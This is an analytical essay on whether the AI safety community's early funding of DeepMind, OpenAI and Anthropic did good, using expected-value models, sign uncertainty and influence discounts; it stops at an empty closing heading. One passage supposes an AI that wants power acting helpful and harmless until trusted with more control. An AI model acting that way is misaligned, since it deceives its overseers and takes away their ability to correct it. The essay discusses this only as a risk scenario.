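# What early support for AI labs teaches about judging today's AI safety bets

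## The early cases and the bets they are used to judge

The safety community is a loose network of researchers, donors and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Since about 2010, its members have helped to build DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They bought shares, made one very large grant, took board seats, introduced founders to investors and steered engineers towards jobs. All three companies are now frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

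The backers feared advanced AI but funded it because they expected somebody to build it anyway, and they wanted the builders to have owners and advisers who cared about the danger. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and invested in two of the three labs, said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), "I want to displace money that doesn't care." People in the safety community still disagree about whether this made the world safer. The disagreement matters because members of the same network are now deciding whether to back a new set of organisations, and the early cases are the main track record they have.

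### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A young company usually raises money by selling equity, or shares of ownership, in rounds, starting with a small seed round followed by series A, B, C and so on. Shareholders profit if the company grows. Ordinary shares also carry votes, including on who sits on the board, the small group that appoints the chief executive and approves major decisions.

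Accounts of Tallinn's part in this differ. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, lists the safety community's support for the labs and counts Tallinn among DeepMind's seed investors. Tallinn has corrected a similar claim, saying that he took no part in the first round and that his fund invested in series B and C, ending up with about 1% of the company. His account is the better evidence because it concerns his own fund's purchases. Semafor adds that he sat on DeepMind's board, which gave him most of his formal influence, since his stake was so small. Google bought the company in 2014.

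Tallinn was already worried about AI when he invested in DeepMind. He dates his change of mind to a four-hour conversation in March 2009, before DeepMind existed, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early research group on AI risk. *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) instead traces his fears to the experience of investing in DeepMind.

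### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shares to sell, so the safety community funded it through a grant. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million, split into $10 million a year for three years. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, lists the grant on the same terms.

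In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member took on oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for basic research, analysis of future policy problems, and research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend).

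OpenAI first asked for money specifically for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, which a recipient can spend on anything. At the time, most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making this grant far larger than its others on AI risk. It was willing to spend heavily for a "relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought that if AI able to transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that it could plan ten years ahead, and preferred staying close to a leading lab and reacting to events over betting on one line of research. Finally, OpenAI had plenty of other income, so it would not come to depend on a single donor.

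Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. Its questions included whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and whether it and OpenAI's leaders still agreed on the main risks. They had not always agreed. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed spreading AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought could turn out to be a good or a bad strategy.

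Open Philanthropy also disclosed some close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the funder and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, so the second and third cases involve a few of the same people.

Accounts differ on whether Tallinn also funded OpenAI. Kahn calls him "an early backer" of the lab, but Semafor reports that he offered to pay for safety research there, met regularly with Dario Amodei and others, and in the end put no money in. Both journalists interviewed Tallinn. Semafor's account is more likely right because it describes the offer and what became of it, while Kahn's is a passing remark, with no sum or date, in an article about a gift to a different company. Kahn may also have meant only that Tallinn was a supporter.

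### Anthropic

Anthropic started in early 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela Amodei its vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety.

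In May of that year Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million series A. Tallinn led the round, and the other named investors were Moskovitz, James McClave, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Polaris Ventures). The company published only the total, so there is no public record of how much came from the safety community. It described its purpose as safety research, and also said it would spend the money on computing-heavy work to develop large AI systems.

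Tallinn did not take a board seat himself, but argued for giving one to someone he trusted, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI then working at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser later served on the board. According to a New York Times report reproduced in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, Moskovitz was only a board observer, meaning he could attend meetings but not vote.

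The series B, in 2022, was nearly five times as large, at $580 million. The lead investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of the biggest donors to the safety community. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Anthropic had about 40 employees, so the money was not mainly for salaries. The company said it would build large-scale infrastructure for experiments on AI models.

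FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. According to crypto.news' *Sovereign funds circle FTX’s $1b stake in Anthropic*, its stake was 8% of the company, in shares that carried no vote on who ran it. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and in 2024 its administrators arranged to sell most of the stake for $884 million to repay customers. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the largest buyer, an investment company with ties to the government of Abu Dhabi, took nearly $500 million worth.

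| Lab | Backer | Support | Formal say |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, before 2014 | Tallinn's fund | Shares bought in series B and C, about 1% of the company | Board seat for Tallinn |
| OpenAI, 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million grant over three years | Board seat for Karnofsky |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $124 million for shares | No seat for Tallinn; Moskovitz an observer |
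| Anthropic, 2022 | FTX, Tallinn and others | $580 million for shares, $500 million of it from FTX | No votes on FTX's shares |

### Help other than money

Some of the support was not financial, and Remmelt lists much of it. MIRI's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, gave Hassabis and Legg the chance to pitch DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their biggest investor. Elon Musk attended a 2015 conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn co-founded, and afterwards co-founded OpenAI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommended jobs at the labs. AI Safety Camp trained newcomers in research, and scholars from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took posts at DeepMind. Tallinn met Dario Amodei through MIRI.

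The evidence of influence is stronger for some of these items than for others. A pitch that led to an investment is a fairly clear link. Musk's attendance at a conference is much weaker evidence, since he might well have helped to start OpenAI without it. The effect of job advice is harder still to trace, because an engineer who followed it may have been about to apply anyway. But the people who joined could easily have mattered more than the money, because a lab with wealthy investors can replace a cheque more easily than it can replace a gifted researcher.

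### Where the labs stand in late 2026

Google owns all of DeepMind and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI team, in 2023. DeepMind's early investors no longer own any part of it as a separate company.

OpenAI, once a simple non-profit, negotiated with regulators and investors during 2025 over how much control the non-profit's board would keep over the business (Fortune, 2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a new structure that October. The Chronicle of Philanthropy values the resulting OpenAI Foundation at roughly $130 billion, much of it on paper as a 26% stake in the business. By June 2026 OpenAI was preparing to go public, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave its latest valuation as $730 billion.

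Anthropic had just overtaken it, at $900 billion, and went public first. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. That was some 650 times the size of the series A and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the largest initial public offering in history. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported that the company began trading the next day at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Moskovitz will not profit personally, because he and Tuna moved their shares, now worth billions, into a non-profit in early 2025. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit.

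### The present bets

Three kinds of decision now face the same donors, investors and job-seekers.

Some can back safety-branded startups, which are for-profit companies that present reducing AI risk as their purpose or product. Such a company might sell tools for testing AI models or monitoring them in use.

Others can fund evaluation organisations, which work outside the labs to test their models or review their safety claims. Many evaluators need a lab's cooperation to do this well, because the lab decides who gets access to a model before release.

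Some can support new frontier labs that promise to put safety first. The best-known is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist.

### Terms for weighing them

Nobody making these choices knows how they will turn out, so the usual tool is expected value. A funder lists the possible outcomes, gives each a value and a probability, multiplies the two and adds up the results. Take a grant with a 5% chance of preventing harm worth 1,000 units, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, which can justify the grant even though it will probably achieve nothing. Open Philanthropy reasoned this way about OpenAI. Now add a 2% chance that the grant causes harm worth 4,000 units. That subtracts 80, and the total drops to −30. (The figures are invented, and in real cases the probabilities are mostly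 guesswork.)

The values in such a sum should be counterfactual effects, the differences between what happened with the support and what would have happened without it. These effects depend heavily on replaceability, the share of a contribution that someone else would have supplied anyway. If other donors would have given OpenAI $24 million of the $30 million, replaceability was 80% and the grant added only $6 million to the lab's budget. The board seat needs its own estimate, since another donor might not have asked for one, or might have filled it with somebody who cared less about safety.

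Tallinn's idea of displacing careless money also depends on whether someone else would have bought his shares. If so, his purchase changed who owned part of the lab but hardly changed how much it could spend. If not, he displaced no one, and his money added to what the lab could spend.

Funding a lab can harm people who had no part in the deal. Economists call this an externality. The standard example is factory smoke, which neighbours breathe without the factory's owner or customers paying for the harm. An acceleration externality is faster progress in AI capabilities that an action causes without its supporters paying for the effects. Anyone who thinks the world needs time to prepare for advanced AI has to count it as a harm. When Tallinn backed Anthropic, he was glad of a lab focused on safety but worried that one more competitor would make everyone move faster.

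## Why the sign of such support is hard to know

Tallinn's unease about Anthropic is an example of sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad, rather than how large it is. Someone who pays for vaccinations may not know whether the money will save two lives or ten, but can be fairly confident that it will not cause any deaths. Someone who funds a frontier lab may be lowering the chance of a catastrophe or raising it. Giving more does not solve this problem, because a larger grant does more damage if the effect turns out to be bad.

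### A simple model

Suppose that support for a lab has only two effects: it makes the lab's work safer, and it brings advanced AI closer. The support is then good on balance when

safety gain × value of safety > speed-up × cost of speed

The value of safety and the cost of speed depend on how AI would go wrong, which nobody knows. So a funder has to work out the difference between the two sides for each scenario, and then take the expected value:

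net effect = Σ p × (G × V − S × C)

Here p is the probability of a scenario, G is the safety gain, V is the value of each unit of that gain, S is the speed-up, and C is the harm from each unit of speed-up. Two scenarios are enough to show how the sign can change.

In one, developers can improve alignment by trial and error on each new model. Karnofsky described a version of this in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He thinks the first AI systems of roughly human ability might have somewhat wrong aims without all seeking power, and that fairly simple measures could get useful work out of them. Even a few months of safety research by these systems might produce much better methods before far more capable ones arrived. A lab with more safety staff would learn more from each round of trial and error, and losing a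 month would matter only moderately.

In the other scenario, which Karnofsky also takes seriously, takeover comes suddenly. An AI that wanted power might do best to be helpful, harm nobody and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. Nobody would have convincing evidence against it, because it would never have misbehaved. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky accepts that researchers might solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he expects that they will have to get it right on the "first critical try". If so, practice on weaker models is worth less, and time to think beforehand is worth more.

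Now take a single grant that adds 5 units of safety and brings advanced AI one month closer. All the numbers are invented.

| | Trial and error works | Takeover is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain × value per unit | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Speed-up × cost per month | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 25 = 25 |
| Net effect | +15 | −20 |

A funder who gives trial and error a 50% chance gets an average of 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5, so the grant does harm on average. A funder who gives it a 60% chance gets 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 20 = +1 and should approve the grant. The break-even point is about 57%. Two funders who agree on every fact about the lab could therefore reach opposite verdicts because they differ by ten percentage points on how AI risk works.

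Real disagreements are much wider than that. In an exchange reproduced in *Quotes*, a compilation of recent warnings about safety work backfiring, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

A modest error can also change the sign, because the net effect is the difference between two large quantities. At even odds, the grant's average benefit is 12.5 and its average harm is 15. If the true benefit were a fifth higher, the two would cancel, and hardly anyone estimates the benefits of AI safety work that precisely.

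### Verdicts on the OpenAI grant

Several people have looked back on Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, and they disagree about whether it did more good than harm. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, commented under Remmelt's list in July 2023 that it was quite likely the best grant the funder had ever made. He thought that the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence, that this influence had led the company to put more emphasis on alignment, and that $30 million was a low price. The main drawback he could imagine was that the grant had served as an endorsement and drawn safety-minded people into jobs at OpenAI. He guessed that their presence had been good on balance, though he did not think their capabilities work was good in itself.

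Nick Laing strongly disagreed with Greenblatt. Neither Greenblatt nor the published case for the grant had mentioned what Laing saw as perhaps the most important danger, that the money had sped up the race. Laing argued that even if the grant had made OpenAI safer, speeding up the whole field very slightly might outweigh that benefit. Greenblatt answered that safety-minded staff had probably sped up AI far more than the money had, which made Laing think even less of the grant.

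Karnofsky, who took the board seat, had given his own view that January on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, but the key sentence is garbled, even in the official transcript. Its literal meaning is that he did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones, followed by the words "not one of the worse ones". If the "don't" earlier in the sentence is a slip, he was calling it one of the better grants. If he meant "nor" rather than "not", he was placing it somewhere in the middle. The favourable reading fits the context better, because he had just said that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions was important and had benefits, and his next sentence turns, with a "but", to things that had not worked out. Laing read the same passage and took Karnofsky to be very unsure of the sign.

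Karnofsky did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He granted that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he guessed that OpenAI cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place would have. He was judging a grant that had put him on OpenAI's board.

### What Greenblatt and Laing disagree about

Greenblatt and Laing then put numbers on their disagreement. Laing had suggested that even a 0.001% contribution to speeding up the race could make the grant strongly negative. Greenblatt asked him to suppose that the grant had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. Laing liked the argument, but his instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than a 5% gain in focus would do good.

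Dividing through the inequality shows what these answers commit them to. Support is good when

cost of speed ÷ value of safety < safety gain ÷ speed-up

The left-hand side is the number of percentage points of extra focus on alignment needed to offset one percentage point of extra speed. Greenblatt accepts 0.001% extra speed for 5% extra focus, which implies that the ratio is below 5 ÷ 0.001 = 5,000. Laing rejects 0.1% for 5%, which implies that it is above 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50.

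Any ratio between 50 and 5,000 is consistent with both of their positions. If they both settled on 500, for instance, they would agree that 5% more focus makes up for any speed-up below 0.01%, and would only need to find out how large the speed-up was. So they may weigh safety against speed in the same way and just have different speed-ups in mind.

If advanced AI was 20 years away when Open Philanthropy made the grant, the 0.001% speed-up that Greenblatt was willing to accept would bring it forward by less than two hours. The 0.1% speed-up that Laing was unwilling to accept would bring it forward by about a week.

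Greenblatt also said that the true speed-up was probably "way, way more than 0.001%", so his trade was a hypothetical and does not describe the grant he was defending. His favourable verdict must rest on a larger safety gain, a much lower cost ratio, or a belief that most of the acceleration would have happened without the grant. (He did say that the grant was not responsible for most of the safety-minded people at OpenAI.)

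The 5% was hypothetical as well. Laing pointed out that the real figure depends on what a "focus on alignment" achieves inside a company that mainly builds capabilities, and he deferred to people closer to the field on that. He added that a decent counterargument could reverse his view. The exchange is useful mainly for showing that this figure is needed and still missing.

### When safety work causes the speed-up

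The model treats the safety gain and the speed-up as separate effects. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives a reason to think one can cause the other. Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily see and understand it. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot.

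Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see that an important problem remains unsolved. Solving that problem removes a reason to wait, so the release comes sooner. That leaves less time to work on illegible problems, which would not have delayed the release because leaders don't recognize them. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative expected value.

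In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai gives examples of problems that have been hard to get across. One is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research. Another is that humans tend to neglect risks while trying to do good. A company seems unlikely to delay a product over either problem.

Success can turn helpful safety work into harmful work. Suppose a researcher persuades the labs that an obscure danger is real. Further work on solving it now brings release closer, which may make that work harmful if other obscure dangers remain. Dai thinks people should be ready to change direction when this happens. Making an obscure danger clear to the labs does not carry the same risk, and Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem.

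Dai's argument applies directly to support for labs. Dai reached it while trying to understand why it felt bad to hear that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field. A company also has commercial reasons to fix faults that customers and regulators can see.

In the worked example, suppose that the 5 units of safety bring release forward by a further month, doubling the speed-up. The net effect falls to 20 − 10 = +10 if trial and error works, and to 5 − 50 = −45 if takeover is sudden. The grant now needs an 82% chance of the trial-and-error scenario to break even, up from 57%.

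One commenter was suspicious of this form of argument, which advises against doing something good because other people will respond badly. Dai replied that capabilities researchers could defend their work the same way, since a more capable AI also does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds the dangerous thing.

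A more practical objection, which Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that solving legible problems may help with solving the rest. Researchers who learn to align today's models, for example by training them on people's ratings of their answers, may gain knowledge and skills they need for harder problems later. Dai questions how promising that route is, and asks whether it would be safer to work on even less legible problems.

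The argument also depends on leaders delaying release when they see a problem. If competition would push them to release anyway, solving the problem doesn't bring the release forward and makes the product safer. So the harm Dai describes is greatest at a fairly responsible lab, the kind that the safety community has preferred to support.

### Odds close to even

Such work can backfire in many other ways. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) cites the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the most infamous case of safety work accelerating AI, and gives seven further kinds of risk. Some of these apply to a lab's backers. Weak or misleading safety work can reassure people who ought to stay worried. Methods for controlling AI may help people who want to seize power, and their rule might be worse than an AI's. Attempts to control AI systems might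 also create an adversarial relationship with them.

Commenters on the list disagreed even about which direction is harmful. Jamie Harris suggested that AI might turn out to be safe and very useful, in which case safety work would have delayed its benefits. Schmied answered that a delay matters little to someone concerned mainly with the very long run. For someone without that concern, the harm from speed in the model could be small, or speed could even be a benefit.

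It is similarly unclear whether having fewer AI labs would be better. *Quotes* also includes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who notes that a few AI companies would be easier to regulate than many and could coordinate more easily. But a few companies with an extremely powerful technology would also hold a great deal of power, which has historically gone badly for everyone else. Helping to start Anthropic added a competitor, so it looks better to people who mainly fear concentrated power than to people who mainly fear a race.

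Schmied nevertheless puts the chance that AI safety work has been good on balance so far at about 60%, though he says this could easily change. Karnofsky was gloomier about individual projects in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Wiblin asked whether someone choosing a well-defined safety project could now be about 60% confident of helping, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were "worse than 51/49", meaning closer still to even, because people tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are.

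If a project does either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, 60/40 odds of doing good give it an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20, while 51/49 odds give it a value of only 2. Near-even odds can still justify the work if the stakes are high enough. This is roughly Karnofsky's position. He thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, because it is so uncertain whether the work will do good or harm.

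Much of the gap between the two men comes from how far ahead they were looking. Wiblin's 60/40 was for how the work would look in 20 to 50 years. He agreed that 51/49 sounded more realistic over billions of years. Karnofsky accepted that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the scope gets smaller, but said most people go into AI hoping for the larger kind of impact. He thought that even handing out bed nets against malaria would be close to 50/50 if judged by its effects on all future generations.

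Wiblin also found it odd that doubling all safety work could be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better, since a larger sample has less noise. If 10,000 independent projects each had a 51% chance of doing good, the chance that most of them did good would be about 98%. With three projects, it would be 51.5%. The gain is smaller still when the projects aren't independent, as with three investments that rest on the same theory of how to make AI safe.

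In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves draws a distinction that helps explain why near-even odds are troubling here. Every act has remote effects that nobody can foresee. Helping a stranger across the road might delay a driver and so change which children are born and how the following decades go. Greaves thinks people can usually ignore such effects, because for every story in which the act causes a disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which it prevents one. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Funding a lab looks like the complex kind, because there are specific reasons to expect both a safety gain and a speed-up, and nothing ensures that they cancel out.

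Anthony DiGiovanni, who compiled *Quotes*, goes further and doubts that anyone can weigh the benefits of work on existential risk from AI against the ways it may backfire precisely enough to judge it positive or negative in expectation "without making an arbitrary call". In the worked example, the original grant is worth making if the probability of the trial-and-error scenario is above 57%. Suppose the evidence is compatible with anything from 40% to 70%. One funder picks 60% and approves the grant, another picks 50% and refuses it, and neither can point to evidence that favours their number.

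DiGiovanni also asks whether anyone has allowed for effects that nobody has thought of yet. In the comments under Schmied's list, he argued that the known effects are a tiny and biased sample of all those that would matter, so even if they are favourable on balance, we can infer little about the rest. Schmied was sympathetic to extrapolating from the known effects and thought people could make some reasonable guesses, but did not offer a full rebuttal.

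There are two other replies. The first is that turning a grant down has remote effects too, so if every weighing is arbitrary, a funder has no more reason to refuse than to give. DiGiovanni's argument is a reason for humility, and perhaps for favouring causes with clearer effects, but it does not make staying out the safe default. The second is that the main harm critics allege in the early cases was foreseen. Tallinn worried about acceleration when he backed Anthropic. If he got the sign wrong, he misjudged the size of a danger he already knew about, and people can get better at that kind of estimate. This reply does not apply to effects centuries from now, where DiGiovanni's case is much stronger.

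### What three linked cases can teach

The outcomes of the early bets are limited evidence about whether such support does more good than harm. There are only three cases, and they share several people. Karnofsky, once on OpenAI's board, now works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded. All the backers also relied on the belief that somebody would build advanced AI anyway, so if that belief was wrong, it undermined all three bets.

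People also study these companies because they succeeded. In 2017 Open Philanthropy thought a third company, Vicarious, might be one of the leading groups working towards transformative AI, alongside OpenAI and DeepMind, but Vicarious published too little for the funder to be confident. It never became a frontier lab, and hardly anybody now asks whether backing it would have been wise. Studying only the successes exaggerates both how much influence an early backer can expect and how much the backing speeds up AI development, because most young labs never become important enough for either.

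How successful a grant looks also depends on when it is judged. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, and a commenter under Remmelt's list wrote that the grant had apparently paid off. That November, Will Aldred pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. He estimated that training compute was growing about 4.2 times a year. At that rate it would grow about 311-fold in four years, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. In May 2024, less than a year after the promise, OpenAI broke up the team that was supposed to use the promised computing power.

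A bad outcome need not mean a bad decision. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his job was to find ten things to try and have nine of them fail embarrassingly, on the chance that the tenth would make up for the rest. This works well when a failure costs only money, but less well when failures can do harm, because the tenth project then has to make up for the damage too. Karnofsky had a separate standard for harm, which was that a funder should not enter a field on a mistaken theory that a little more homework would have exposed, and should do roughly everything it reasonably can to understand the downsides of a big decision.

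By that standard, the grant should be judged on whether Open Philanthropy weighed acceleration in 2017. Its published case for the grant does not mention acceleration, as Laing said. But Open Philanthropy wrote that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be prohibitively difficult, so the omission does not prove that nobody considered it. Open Philanthropy planned to ask, when the grant came up for renewal, whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI to become one. OpenAI could have met the second condition while speeding up the whole field.

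All three stories are also unfinished, since nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will go well. Even if it does, that would be only weak evidence that supporting the labs helped. Suppose the support either cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8% or raised it to 12%, and both seem equally likely. If no catastrophe happens, an outcome that had a 92% chance if the support helped and an 88% chance if it did harm, the probability that it helped rises from 50% to 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.88), or about 51%.

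The steps in between are easier to learn from. We can ask whether other investors were ready to put up the same money, whether a board member changed a decision, whether safety staff stayed, and whether competitors sped up in response. Documents and witnesses could answer many of these questions, and the answers would improve the estimates of the safety gain and the speed-up. But they would not show which scenario the world is in, and in the worked example a different scenario was enough to change the sign.

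## Discounting the influence a supporter expects

Much of the safety gain that early supporters hoped for depended on their influence over the labs. Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant mainly for the accompanying partnership, and Tallinn argued over who should sit on Anthropic's board because he expected directors to matter. But influence can fail or fade, so a supporter has to apply an influence discount, which reduces the amount of influence they expect.

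### A chain of five links

Supporters who want to change what a lab does need several things to go right in turn. They need access to the people who decide, and those people have to listen and decide something differently as a result. Then the change has to last, and it has to lower the chance of a catastrophe.

The probabilities below are invented. Each one assumes that the earlier links have held.

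| Link | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The supporter gets access | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The lab's leaders listen | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A decision changes | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| The change lasts | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| The change matters | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Together, these estimates give the supporter a 3% chance of making a lasting change that matters, an influence discount of 97%. The discount is this large even though a board seat at a leading lab looks like a strong position and none of the estimates is especially pessimistic. A supporter who would value that change at 1,000 units should value the seat at 30.

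Improving some links would also raise the total more than improving others. Guaranteed access would raise it only from 3% to 3.75%, whereas doubling the chance of changing a decision would raise it to 6%. Money mainly buys access, which is already the strongest link in this example.

A good objection to this kind of calculation is that almost anything looks unlikely if you split it into enough steps and give each one a cautious probability. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and part of his complaint is that people forget routes that skip a step. For instance, a chief executive might drop a risky plan because they expect a director to object, even if the director never says anything.

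A director also gets more than one try, but the tries are not independent, because a director who loses the seat loses all of them. If they were independent, a 3% chance on each of 20 decisions would give a 46% chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that access and durability either hold or fail for the whole period (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), and that only the other three links vary between decisions (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075). The chance of at least one success is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.925²⁰), or about 32%, and no number of further decisions could raise it above 40%. So a long-serving director is worth far more than a single 3% chance, provided that the seat and its results survive.

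### The OpenAI seat

Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Some people thought this was a bargain for a board seat, but Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, most obviously a public endorsement from the largest funder of AI safety work.

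Commenters pointed out that pledged money has not necessarily been received, so the grant might have made up more than 3% of OpenAI's budget. Hoffman replied that this would be worse, because the funder would then be substantially enlarging an organisation that he thought increased the danger. Others doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it already had famous founders and could hire the people it wanted. Hoffman was thinking of newcomers a year later, who would find OpenAI among the funder's safety grants and take that as a recommendation.

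I think Hoffman's point still holds, at least in part, despite these replies. A funder gives up money and reputation at the start to gain access, and gets neither back if a later step towards influence fails, so the discount applies only to the benefits.

Karnofsky's job on the board was largely to keep safety and governance on the agenda and to get the other leaders to spend time on them. Outsiders can check very little of that work. The safety community lost its representative on the board in 2021, when he left because his wife was helping to launch Anthropic, which gave him a conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year.

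Toner's experience suggests that even 0.8 may be too high for access. Directors can't vote on what they don't know about, and she said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

On November 17, 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within days, one of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, publicly said he regretted his part. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back four days after the dismissal, while most of the directors who had removed him, including Toner, were leaving.

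OpenAI's directors made about the biggest decision a board can make when they dismissed Altman, and it didn't last a week. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff could leave with the investors' support, and a lab without its staff is worth very little. Anyone who estimates influence by counting board votes will miss the power that staff and investors hold.

The episode tests whether directors can hold to a decision that staff and investors both oppose. But it is a poor test of whether a safety objection can win, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, led to the dismissal.

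It is hard to see how a funder could have kept the seat, though some people in the safety community still think the grant was reasonable and that the mistake was failing to keep it. The grant ran for only three years, and by the end of 2023 the person in the seat had used her vote and lost.

### What the non-profit kept

OpenAI's non-profit also nearly lost control of the business. In December 2024 the company proposed making the non-profit a shareholder that mostly gave out grants. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would not accept this, and the version they approved in October 2025 gave the non-profit a much stronger position.

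The non-profit's power comes from its right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. This right is separate from its 26% stake, which would not give it control by itself. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can also demand changes to safety procedures, and can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. The attorneys general get regular meetings with the non-profit's board and senior staff, and 21 days' notice of any change that might weaken their oversight. They can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreement.

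The two officials could intervene because OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a charity with a legally binding purpose. That legal form has outlasted every director the safety community helped put on the board. Open Philanthropy can't take credit for it, since OpenAI adopted it before the grant.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the new powers work. Stokel-Walker writes that in ordinary cases, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee began with four part-time members and no permanent staff. Many of the non-profit's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law, said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

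Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time of the 2017 grant, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its safety committee in September 2026. He can observe the commercial board but has no vote there. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

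Christiano also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This partly answers Hoffman's worry, though a newcomer may notice Christiano's name on the board and never read the statement. Christiano presents himself as bringing expertise, which suggests that someone with these concerns can reach an OpenAI board without a funder's grant.

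### DeepMind's bid for independence

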